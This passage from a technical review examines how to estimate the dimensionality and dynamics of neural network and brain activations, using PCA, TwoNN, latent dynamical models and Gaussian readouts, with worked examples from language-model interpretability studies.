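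Working backwards from the post-activations is harder. For latent variables spread evenly over a sphere and units with random weights, Schmutz and colleagues conjecture that the variance of the n-th component falls off as n to the power −α, with

α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1)

where d is the number of latent variables and p describes the activation function. A step has p = 0, and a rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, has p = 1. Their simulations agreed with the formula. An exponent of 1.5 could thus come from three latent variables and a step, or from seven and a rectified linear unit.

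Brain recordings reveal neither p nor the pre-activations, but in an artificial network a researcher knows the activation function and can record its inputs and outputs. Running PCA on both is a quick first test. If the inputs have far fewer dimensions than the outputs, the units' nonlinearity created the extra ones. This test suits a recurrent layer or the hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward block. It does not apply directly to the residual stream, because no activation function follows it.

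For the brain, Schmutz and colleagues had to infer the pre-activation dimension. Their Neural Cross-Encoder splits the recorded neurons at random into a source set and a target set. A neural network compresses the source activity into a few latent variables, and the method predicts each target neuron's activity by passing a weighted sum of those variables through a rectified power function. Predicting one set from the other discards fluctuations that neurons do not share. Without any of its nonlinearities, the method is reduced rank regression, a standard linear method.

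They applied both versions to recordings from the visual cortex of awake mice, with about 19,000 neurons recorded at a time. The table gives the average number of latent variables each version needed to predict 95% of the explainable variance in held-out data. "Explainable" variance here means the most that either version could predict.

| Activity | Neural Cross-Encoder | Linear version |
|---|---|---|
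| Drifting gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

For gratings, the nonlinear readout cut the number of dimensions by more than half, in line with what Gao and colleagues found in monkeys. Without a stimulus, it reduced the number by only half a dimension, less than the variation between recordings, so the linear readout missed little. For natural images, the linear readout's number is misleadingly low because it explained a smaller share of the variance overall. The nonlinear readout's number was high, but each recording yielded only a few thousand training examples, and Schmutz and colleagues accept that more data or another model might still find a low-dimensional description.

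The readout of the Neural Cross-Encoder can only rise or stay flat as the weighted sum of latent variables increases. This restriction is meant to make the number of latent variables describe the pre-activations. In the two-frequency example, a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ peaks once per turn, and a function that never decreases cannot turn that peak into three. The Neural Cross-Encoder would therefore need more than two latent variables, while fLDS would need only two because its readout has hidden layers.

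### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

TwoNN is one of the most widely used estimators of intrinsic dimension. For each point it uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose that, over distances this short, the points are scattered evenly across a d-dimensional surface. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere within that radius. A ball with half the radius has (½)^d of the volume, so r₂ is more than twice r₁ with probability (½)^d. For any ratio m above one,

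P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m^(−d)

The ratio r₂/r₁ follows a Pareto distribution whose shape parameter is the dimension d. The average of log(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, so the estimate of d is one divided by the observed average. The method doesn't require choosing a variance threshold, an advantage that *EVA* (2026) mentions when applying it to a transformer trained on gene activity.

Data recorded at regular time steps can make this estimate fail. If θ in the two-frequency example advances in equal steps around a single turn, the points just before and after each point are equally far from it. Every ratio is then one, every logarithm is zero, and the estimate is infinite. Sampling moments at random gives the correct answer of about one.

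In high dimensions, the ratios get closer to 1. The median ratio is 2 when d is 1, 1.035 when d is 20, and 1.007 when d is 100. A realistic sample is also far too sparse to cover a high-dimensional surface evenly. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that TwoNN underestimates high dimensions and that the shortfall grows steeply with the true dimension.

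Estimates of intrinsic dimension for language models are low compared with network width. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, tested six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found intrinsic dimensions of 1% to 3% of the width. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that hidden states during reasoning have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 across subjects and model sizes, while their overall dimension varies widely. Given the known bias, these figures are better read as lower limits.

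*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) compares TwoNN and PCA on the same activations for every attention head in five vision transformers, using 80,000 images. In the early layers, the two methods gave similar dimension estimates. With depth, the TwoNN estimate rose and then fell, while the number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance kept growing. Maiorca concludes that the activations of later heads lie on more curved surfaces. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because a 99% threshold counts many weak components, as the square waves showed, and TwoNN tends to underestimate the dimension.

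Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection to estimates of intrinsic dimension. They prove that a Lipschitz map, which can stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor, cannot increase the intrinsic dimension, and nearly every layer in common use is such a map. Yet estimates commonly rise through the early layers, so even their relative changes cannot be tracking the true value. The theorem applies less directly to the language models in their study, because they measured only the last token's vector. Attention can add information from other tokens to that vector, giving it more degrees of freedom even when the full set of vectors gains none. But they also found that the estimates rose and fell with the entropy of the PCA spectrum, which measures how evenly the variance is spread across principal components. The estimates may therefore largely reflect linear structure, even though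 the method is intended to detect curvature.

One way to separate the two is to draw the same number of random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations, and run TwoNN on those too. The Gaussian points have the same principal components but no curvature. In the two-frequency example, they would give an estimate of about four, compared with one for the real data. If the two estimates are close, there is little sign that a nonlinear readout would help. If the estimate for the real data is much lower, the cause could be either curvature or tight clusters.

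A curved surface can need many more principal components than its intrinsic dimension, as the head-direction ring did, so a low intrinsic dimension does not justify keeping equally few components. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pooled residual-stream vectors from all layers of a language model, obtained a TwoNN estimate of 2.98 and so kept three principal components. Their rule would keep only one component for the two-frequency curve, which would discard 75% of the variance and assign the same value to different phases. Three components are convenient to plot, but the TwoNN estimate does not guarantee that they contain the structure. To make use of an intrinsic dimension of three, a researcher needs a nonlinear map with three latent variables.

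### When vector length dominates

PCA can also make activations look simpler than they are. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) recorded the residual stream of Google's open model Gemma 3 4B as it processed 85 prompts about contradictions and paradoxes. At layer 12, the first principal component held 92.2% of the variance, so the usual 80% threshold would have put the linear dimension at one. But that component had a correlation of 0.99995 with the vectors' length. After Lee scaled every vector to the same length, the first component held only 26.1% of the variance, so reaching 80% would take at least four components.

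A latent dynamical model fitted to the raw vectors would probably use its first latent variable for length too, since length accounts for most of the variance. Length may matter to how the network works, but a transformer like Gemma rescales the vector before each block processes it, so much of the variation in length has little direct effect on what the block computes.

Normalising also moves every point onto a sphere, so a straight line that misses the origin becomes an arc. A nonlinear model could then beat PCA by fitting a curve that the preprocessing introduced. If the advantage appears only after normalisation, this is the first explanation to rule out.

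### What PCA misses and what every linear map misses

A linear map trained on labels can find a direction that PCA discards because its variance is low, so PCA's failure alone does not justify a nonlinear model.

For example, suppose a hidden process moves among three states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on its state. An observer who sees only the tokens can track the probability that the process is in each state. These three probabilities make up the belief state, and because they add up to one, the belief state is a point in a triangle. The belief states that can occur all lie in this flat triangle, even though they may form an intricate fractal.

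Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Three were three-state processes of this kind, and two came from a more general class whose latent state is a vector of three numbers. The training data did not mark which part of a token came from which process, but a linear regression from the activations still recovered the belief geometry of all five with high accuracy. Each process needs two dimensions, ten in total, and after training about ten principal components held 95% of the variance. PCA therefore gave the right number of dimensions, but it does not separate the five processes or identify what the dimensions mean. The regression does both, but only if the researcher already knows the belief states.

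In the same experiment, training produced the flat arrangement, although the network could have represented every combination of hidden states jointly. The joint representation would have placed the activations on a curved surface, where a nonlinear readout would have helped. Ten numbers would have determined each point on that surface, but capturing 95% of the variance would have taken 135 principal components. When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on one another in ways the flat arrangement could not capture, the networks still learned the flat arrangement first and added dimensions only gradually.

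The belief states also have nonlinear dynamics, because when a token arrives, the observer multiplies the old belief by a matrix specific to that token and divides the result by its sum. fLDS cannot reproduce this update with its single fixed matrix, and a flexible readout would not help because it does not change the dynamics.

#### Circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a different search and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and ran PCA on the result. For some groups, the days or months lay in calendar order around a circle,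 usually in the second and third components because the first tracked intensity, much as in Lee's data.

Engels and colleagues agree that these features are linear in the sense that a low-dimensional flat space contains them, but they dispute that a single direction is enough. A linear method can find a circle by isolating the right plane, and only converting the two coordinates into one angle requires a nonlinear step. The plane also affects the output. When Engels and colleagues moved a weekday to another position on the circle in an early layer, the answer to prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer's activation.

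Fitting a latent model with a continuous state to such a circle might lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the gaps between days in Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation toward the next day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. Moving an activation along the ring also had almost no effect on the model's predicted hour. A nonlinear readout could fit a smooth ring through the seven clusters, but most of that ring would describe states the network does not visit.

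#### A curve that counts characters

A better candidate for a nonlinear readout comes from text with a fixed line width, where a model has to predict when a line will end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. A linear regression on the residual stream after the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these averages, although one number determines the position along the curve.

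The two findings are compatible. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B winds like a helix in two dimensions while rising almost steadily along a third. A regression needs only the direction of the rise. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the winding makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than they would be along a single direction, and it takes up fewer dimensions than a separate direction for each count would. Replacing the part of the activation in the six-dimensional space was enough to change where the model broke the line, so the curve is part of the computation.

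A nonlinear readout could describe this curve with one latent variable instead of six. But Gurnee and colleagues found the curve in averages sorted by a quantity they already knew. In raw activations, it overlaps with everything else the model represents at that point in the text, and training a latent model to reconstruct the whole activation vector does not specifically favor finding it.

Other counts are less curved. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, applied the same kind of analysis to three open models. For bracket depth and table columns, one component explained over 90% of the variance among the averages. Code indentation needed two or three components, and the size of numbers needed four or five, with no clear order along them. But in one model, bracket depths from 2 to 10 had nearly identical average directions, so the leading component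 mostly separated depth zero from the rest.

#### Onion codes

Recurrent networks can store information in a way that linear probes cannot decode. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe networks that keep several items in the same subspace at different orders of magnitude. They compare the items to the layers of an onion because any direction through the subspace crosses several of them.

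Linear methods can miss information even in a single unit. Suppose its activation is a + 0.1b, where a and b are each either 1 or −1. The four possible activations are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, and a is the sign of the activation. The corresponding values of b are −1, 1, −1 and 1, so no single cut-off separates them. A linear regression on the activation explains about 1% of the variance in b. Recovering b takes a nonlinear procedure, such as finding a from the sign and subtracting it.

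The model needs a nonlinear encoder and an assumption that the items take only a few discrete values. A flexible readout would not help, because the path from the stored items to the activation is already linear. Models fitted to explain variance would also tend to fail to capture b, which contributes only 1% of it.

### Many small flat pieces

Researchers who suspect curvature can also try something between one flat space and one curved surface. A mixture of factor analysers covers the data with many small flat patches. Inside patch k, an activation is

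x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the centre of the patch, z is a short latent vector and W_k is a matrix that gives the patch its orientation. Each patch is an ordinary linear model with Gaussian noise, and curvature comes from the way the patches tilt relative to one another. Eight straight segments, for instance, can follow a circle to within about 4% of its radius.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted such mixtures to the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations, using up to 32,000 patches with ten latent dimensions each. Some patches covered a single word in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as films. Neighbouring patches often covered a larger concept together. In most of their tests, moving an activation toward the centre of a patch steered the model's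 text more effectively than sparse-autoencoder features did. This suggests that the patches correspond to something the model uses.

The mixture is simple to fit, but at Llama's width of 4,096, it takes about 1.4 billion numbers to specify the centres and orientations of 32,000 patches. Each patch also has its own coordinates, so the mixture would not provide a single character count that runs from 1 to 150.

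If a mixture predicts held-out activations better than one linear model of the same latent dimension, that is evidence that the activations don't lie in a single flat space. It isn't necessarily evidence of a curve, because seven separate clusters, one for each day of the week, would produce the same result. The order in which a network moves between patches could help distinguish a continuous path from jumps among clusters, but the mixture, like PCA, ignores order.

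## Choosing what counts as time

A latent dynamical model, unlike PCA, needs the activations in order, because its matrix A describes how one state leads to the next. Brain recordings are already ordered by time. In a language model, a researcher can follow the vectors along the text, up through the layers, or from the end of one sentence to the end of the next, and each choice produces a different dataset from the same network.

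### The Markov condition

A sequence of states satisfies the Markov condition if the present state, together with any new input, contains everything from the past that affects the next state. fLDS assumes this of its latent state z(t) but doesn't require it of the recorded activations x(t). A small z(t) therefore has to summarise the past in a few numbers, which is more plausible if the network already keeps such a summary.

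The hidden activation of a simple recurrent network is its full state, because the next activation depends only on the current one and the next input item. Two runs that reach the same hidden activation and then receive the same items will therefore coincide from then on, whatever came before. An LSTM, a common recurrent design, also carries a second memory vector, so its state is both vectors together.

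For transformers, *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of trajectory. A horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's vector at one layer as the text grows, while a vertical trajectory follows a single token's vector up through the layers.

### Token positions at a fixed layer

*ControlJEPA* (2026) models the horizontal trajectory at the last layer as if it came from a recurrent network, with each hidden vector a function of the previous one and the new token. This is only an approximation for a transformer. Suppose a prompt contains a password, then a page of unrelated text, then a request for the password. The hidden vectors for the page may contain little information about the password, because attention can retrieve it later from its original position. Two prompts with different passwords could therefore reach nearly the same vector at the end of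 the page, receive the same request and then diverge.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves that a transformer's complete state is the set of keys and values from every layer and every position so far. Together with the next token, this set determines the next set exactly. Attention computes a key and a value from the vector at each position. The key determines how much weight later tokens give that position, and the value carries the content they receive. Later tokens cannot change earlier vectors, so each step only adds to the set. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the state grows by 18,432 numbers per token and reaches almost 19 million at the full context of 1,024 tokens.

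Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a transformer is in effect a recurrent network with a hidden state of unlimited size. This state consists of the stored keys and values. They also found that models sometimes did nearly as well on long-range tasks with an eighth of it, though for a long context that is still many vectors.

In the equations Pakniyat sets out for horizontal trajectories, a layer computes its output at one position from the vectors that enter it at that position and earlier ones, never from its own output at the previous position. If a researcher overwrites layer 12's output at one token of a fixed text, layer 12's output at the next token stays the same, and only higher layers change. A matrix A fitted along this axis therefore describes a statistical regularity in the activations, not a step of the network's computation. A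 layer's output at one token can affect its output at the next only when the model writes its own text, through the token it generates.

Jaca and colleagues saw the effects of the missing state in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made tiny changes to the embedding of a prompt and let the model continue without random sampling. In about 90% of pairs, the changed and unchanged runs first chose the same tokens, and the distance between their current vectors could shrink. Then one token differed and the runs separated abruptly. The change had remained in the prompt's vectors, where attention could still reach it.

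Restricting attention to a sliding window supported this explanation. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. With medium windows, they stayed together because identical new tokens pushed the altered prompt out of the window before it could change which token was chosen. The delayed split returned only with long windows. Jaca and colleagues compare the model to a delay system, whose next state depends on a stretch of past states. Stacking neighbouring vectors could approximate that stretch, but 16 vectors of this model's width make 24,576 numbers per step and would still leave out earlier text, such as a password on the previous page.

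### Separating inputs from internal dynamics

Every new token also pushes the state somewhere, and a model can represent this with an input term:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t) + noise

Here u(t) is the input that arrives between steps t and t+1, such as the embedding of the next token, and the matrix B determines how it changes the latent state. The fLDS model of Gao and colleagues has no input term, so the process noise has to account for the effect of the inputs. If the inputs have a pattern in time, the fitted A will include that pattern.

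Take a network with one unit and no memory, so that z(t+1) = u(t). The text supplies ten tokens with u = 1, then ten with u = −1, and so on. A researcher who ignores the input fits z(t+1) = a z(t) by least squares. Out of every 20 steps, 18 repeat the previous value and two reverse it, which gives

a = (18 − 2) / 20 = 0.8

The fitted model keeps 80% of its state at each step, but the real network keeps none, so all the apparent memory comes from the text. Fitting z(t) and u(t) together gives the correct values, a = 0 and b = 1.

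Something similar probably happened in the visual cortex recordings that Gao and colleagues used. A latent state that rotates in step with the drifting grating describes the stimulus at least as much as it describes the cortex.

Inputs can also hide dynamics that are really there. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, give an example in which the state grows by half at each step, but a controller subtracts the whole current state:

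x(t+1) = 1.5 x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −x(t)

Starting from 4, the states are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. A model fitted without the input is stable, with the state halving at each step, but the real system would grow without limit if the controller stopped. Recording the input is not enough to correct this, because u is always −x and any pair with a − b = 0.5 fits perfectly, including a = 1.5 with b = 1 and a = 0.5 with b = 0. Proctor and colleagues recover a = 1.5 here because they supply the value of b.

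A language model that writes its own text has a feedback loop of this kind, since each token it receives depends on its earlier activations. Text by another author is less correlated with those activations, but some correlation remains because a good model can partly predict the next token. A and B should therefore be easier to separate using activations recorded on such text.

Neuroscientists usually know less about the inputs to the system they study. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, observations alone cannot distinguish a system driven purely by inputs from one that runs by itself. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* found that two kinds of linear model explained recordings from the prefrontal cortex. In one, the task's context changed the inputs, and in the other it changed the internal dynamics. Perturbing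 the activity could distinguish them. *BRAID* points out that studies often don't use even easily measured inputs. In an artificial network, the inputs are recorded and perturbations are easy. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) fitted the equation above, without noise, to recurrent networks for reinforcement learning, with the agent's observation, last action and last reward as u(t). It then compared the networks' internal dynamics separately from how they took in inputs.

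For a transformer's horizontal trajectory, the input at each step includes both the new token's embedding and the content that attention brings in from earlier positions. If u(t) includes the attention output as well as the embedding, it will contain much of the context that the latent state was supposed to summarise.

### How long activations persist along the text

Even without a true Markov state, a horizontal trajectory may contain slow variables, such as the topic of a passage, that a latent model could track. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how long activations stay similar. They centred the activations φ at each layer and scaled them so that their squared length averages one. The autocorrelation at lag τ is then

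c(τ) = average of φ(T − τ) · φ(T)

where T is a reference position. It is one at lag zero and falls toward zero as the two activations become unrelated.

To know what to expect, they generated sentences of 32 tokens from a binary tree with five levels. Starting from a symbol at the root, fixed rules replace each symbol with one of eight possible pairs, and the bottom row of the tree is the sentence. Symbols one level above the tokens govern two tokens each, symbols two levels above govern four, and symbols three levels above govern eight. A five-layer transformer learned to predict the sentences almost optimally.

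If the network infers a hidden symbol once it has seen all the tokens beneath it, and keeps that symbol until the next larger group is complete, then the autocorrelation measured from the second-to-last token should drop in steps, after lags 1, 3 and 7. The measured curves roughly matched this prediction. In the fourth layer, the persistent symbols accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation, depending on the lag. The steps also appeared one at a time during training, as the network learned successive levels of the tree. The prediction was specific enough that the data could have contradicted it, but the test covered only one grammar and one training run.

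Cagnetta and Acevedo examined five open models, with 160 million to 9 billion parameters, on ordinary text. In each model, the autocorrelation summed over all lags rose with depth. The number of consecutive tokens for which a typical sparse-autoencoder feature stayed active also rose, although this number levelled off or dipped in the last quarter of the layers. Removing one persistent feature from the activations lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, while removing an active but short-lived feature lowered it by at most 0.7%.

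Some of the increase with depth does not depend on token order. Shuffling the tokens' positions left a constant part of the autocorrelation, because each text has its own average activation. Subtracting that average left a curve that flattened out in the second half of the network. Anyone fitting a latent model along the text should probably subtract it too, or one latent variable may be used to represent a constant.

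A linear latent state with a multiplier close to one is a poor match for a variable that holds its value for a long time and then jumps. Suppose a variable keeps one value for eight tokens, then takes a new, unrelated value, and that the values have a variance of one. Neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 7/8, so the best single multiplier is 0.875. Under the fitted model, the variable changes by about 0.5 at every step, whereas the real variable stays constant for seven steps and then changes by about 1.4. Real values eight tokens apart are unrelated, but the model still predicts a correlation of 0.34. The model's latent path would lag behind the jumps and drift while the variable is constant.

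The autocorrelation alone is not enough to tell a switching variable from a smooth one. A variable that switches between 1 and −1 with a 5% chance per token has an autocorrelation of 0.9 to the power τ, the same as a smooth linear state that keeps 0.9 of its value at each token. The definition also counts a variable only if the network encodes it in the same direction at both positions, so it would exclude a persistent variable whose direction rotates between them.

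### Sentence ends

If the slow variables change mainly between sentences, a researcher can record one activation vector at the end of each sentence in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This removes much of the word-by-word variation and turns a jump at a sentence boundary into an ordinary time step. Dynamical models that switch between several linear regimes suit this choice.

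Sampling less often does not restore the Markov condition, because attention can still reach any earlier sentence. It also makes the input harder to specify, since a whole sentence of tokens arrives between states. Jaca and colleagues found that trajectories built from sentences separated more smoothly than those built from tokens. However, they obtained their sentence vectors by passing the finished text through a separate encoder, so the result is more about the meaning of the text than the activations of the model that wrote it.

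Some models reason in vectors instead of writing words at each step. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats these vectors as a trajectory and measures its stability, the size of its steps and the consistency of their direction. The analyst does not have to divide this sequence into sentences, but attention can still draw on earlier steps.

### Layers for a fixed token

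Along a vertical trajectory, the vectors of all the tokens at one layer determine their vectors at the next in a single step of computation, so together they can serve as the state. The last token's vector can also serve as the state on its own if the earlier tokens' vectors count as inputs, because the last token cannot affect them.

When layers are treated as time steps, the rule changes at every step. Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that each layer has its own weights and that depth gives only about 6 to 100 steps, too few for the usual long-run concepts such as attractors. A single matrix A fitted across layers therefore averages over different maps. For example, if one layer doubles a component and the next halves it, a component that starts at 1 goes to 2 and back to 1. The least-squares multiplier is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²) = 0.8, so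 the fitted model describes a steady decay of 20% per step, which matches neither layer.

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) avoided this by using a different matrix for each layer. For a given prompt, they held the earlier tokens fixed, measured how small changes to the last token's vector carried through each layer, and compressed the result to 32 dimensions. They then predicted how much adding a direction for a concept such as toxicity at each layer would change the final concept score. The average rank correlation between the predicted and real effects was about 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large.

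These matrices describe small deviations from one prompt's trajectory, and they change from prompt to prompt. One of the 32 dimensions was always the concept direction. The result therefore supports local linearity, but not a single A for all layers and inputs. Jaca and colleagues' measurements support the same conclusion. The effect of a small change to one token was proportional to the size of the change, as a linear map requires, but across depth the effect rose quickly, levelled off and then shrank in the last layers.

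An fLDS model could also have a separate transition matrix for each step between layers. With ten latent variables and 32 layers, the 31 matrices would have 3,100 entries in total, and the posterior would still link only neighbouring steps. Dynamic mode decomposition across layers usually keeps a single matrix, which makes its eigenvalues easier to interpret but less trustworthy.

### Both axes at once

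In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) combined the two axes, layers and tokens, into one sequence. For each token in turn, they listed the change in its vector at each layer. They then trained a small LSTM on the whole sequence to judge whether a candidate answer was correct, using one set of questions for training and eight others for testing. The table gives its average accuracy on those eight with Llama 3.1 8B, along with the accuracy of a classifier that ignores order.

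| Sequence | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Final token, all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| All tokens and layers | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| All tokens and layers, order ignored | 73.2% | 72.8% |

Depth was more useful than the text axis, and adding the other tokens to depth helped a lot in one case and hardly at all in the other. The gap between the last two rows suggests that order matters, but the classifier that ignored order also had a different design. Running the same LSTM on shuffled steps would have been a cleaner test. A sequence that is useful to a classifier may not suit a dynamical model. This one jumps from each token's last layer back to the first layer of the next token, and a single matrix A would have to describe both that jump and the ordinary steps between layers.

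### How much data each choice yields

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, with 25 tokens per sentence, and the transformer has 32 layers.

| Time axis | Does the state determine the next one, given the input? | Sequences | Steps per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of a recurrent network | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Token positions at one layer | no | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sentence ends at one layer | no | 1,000 | 40 |
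| Layers for one token | yes, if earlier tokens count as input, but by a different rule at each layer | 1,000,000 | 32 |

A recurrent network is the best test of whether fLDS works, because its state and inputs are known and the same update rule applies at every step. For a transformer, treating depth as time comes closest to the experiments fLDS was designed for. It gives many short trials with a common starting point, and step 10 is the same layer in every trial. Trials from the same text are not independent, because their tokens share context, so a fair test has to hold out whole texts.

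Token positions are a better choice of time step than layers for tracking anything that lasts, such as a topic or an unfinished argument. A latent variable that keeps 0.99 of its value at each step takes 69 steps to halve, and most models have fewer layers than that. Taking one step at the end of each sentence covers longer spans of text but yields fewer time steps. At about 25 tokens per sentence, each chain of thought would need about 2,250 tokens to match the 90 bins per trial that Gao and colleagues had from visual cortex.

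## Adapting the noise model to exact activations

PfLDS cannot describe activations without modification, because its Poisson readout assigns probability only to non-negative integers, while activations are real numbers of either sign. A network given the same prompt twice also computes the same activations, apart from rounding, whereas a brain's responses to a repeated stimulus vary. Replacing the Poisson distribution with a Gaussian takes one line of code, but a model that assumes noise behaves oddly when the data have almost none.

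### A Gaussian readout

In the Gaussian version, the latent state follows the same linear dynamics as before, and the readout f is still a neural network, now without the final exponential. Each of the n units has the activation

x_i(t) = f_i(z(t)) + Gaussian noise of variance σ²

Writing ‖v‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a vector v, and T for the number of steps, the ELBO becomes

ELBO = −E_q[Σ_t ‖x(t) − f(z(t))‖²] / (2σ²) − (nT/2) log(2πσ²) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

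The first two terms replace the Poisson score, and the third is unchanged. Hernandez and colleagues used a version of this kind as a baseline for voltage recordings, which are also continuous.

A smaller σ penalizes reconstruction errors more heavily, but it also improves the bound through the middle term. Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2021) prove in *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data* that these effects balance when σ² equals the average squared reconstruction error per unit. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a readout on the same kind of bound, but it treats every data point separately and has no dynamics. Most of the theory about exact data concerns VAEs, and much of it also applies to models with dynamics.

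### The posterior shrinks to a point

A latent variable with a prior variance of 1 has a prior precision of 1, since precision is the inverse of variance. Independent observations add to that precision. A Poisson neuron whose log rate rises one for one with the latent variable adds about as much as its expected spike count. A hundred such neurons, each averaging 0.1 spikes per bin, therefore add about 10, which brings the total precision to about 11 and the posterior variance to about 1/11, or 0.09.

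A Gaussian unit with noise variance σ² whose activation rises one for one with the latent variable adds 1/σ² to the posterior precision. With σ² = 10⁻⁶ and 4,096 such units, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the total precision is about 4 × 10⁹ and the posterior variance is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Koehler and colleagues derive the general formula for the posterior variance in linear VAEs, σ²/(a² + σ²), where a² is the sum of the squared slopes.

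At that precision, neighbouring steps add almost nothing to the estimate of the state. Suppose the latent variable keeps 0.99 of its value at each step, with enough process noise to hold its variance at 1. For the hundred neurons, using a long trial instead of a single bin cuts the posterior variance from 0.091 to 0.022. For the 4,096 units, it cuts the variance by about two parts in a hundred million. The linear dynamics therefore no longer help estimate the state, as they did for spikes, and are useful only for describing how it moves.

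The value 10⁻⁶ is optimistic, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If the readout leaves a tenth of each unit's variance unexplained and the units have a variance of about 1, then σ² is 0.1 and the posterior variance is still only 0.00002. This variance is too small because the model treats the 4,096 leftover errors as independent. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.01, the 4,096 units would provide only as much information as about 98 independent ones, and the correct variance would be 42 times larger.

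Latent variables that the readout ignores do not shrink. Their slopes are zero, so the formula leaves them at the prior variance of 1. *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes the same selective effect in nonlinear models, where a vanishing σ drives the encoder's variance to zero along the dimensions that carry information about the data. (The VAE literature uses "posterior collapse" for something else, a posterior that merely copies the prior.)

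### A likelihood with no upper limit

The log-likelihood of spike data cannot exceed zero, because the probability of a spike count cannot exceed one, but a Gaussian density has no upper limit. If the readout can reconstruct the activations exactly, the error term vanishes and the middle term of the ELBO grows without bound as σ falls. Each tenfold cut in σ adds 4,096 × log 10, or about 9,431, to that term for a single step. With ten latent variables, the KL penalty for the narrower posterior offsets about 23 of that increase.

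Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, prove a general form of this for VAEs with flexible networks and enough latent variables. For any σ², some smaller value gives a better score once the rest of the model has adjusted, and the reconstruction becomes perfect as σ² approaches zero.

The problem is worse if the readout also outputs a variance for each latent state, a common option in VAE software. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, show that one hidden unit is enough to break such a model. They set the mean output to a single data point for every latent state, and let the variance stay near 1 on one half of the latent space and fall toward zero on the other. The density at the chosen point then grows without limit, while the broad half keeps the density at all other points above a fixed level, so the likelihood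 becomes infinite even though the model has learned only one data point. Sharing a single σ across all states prevents this, because shrinking σ then lowers the density at every badly reconstructed point.

Mattei and Frellsen also prove that putting a lower bound on the variance keeps the likelihood from growing without limit. If σ² is at least ξ, the log-likelihood of one activation vector is at most −(n/2) log(2πξ).

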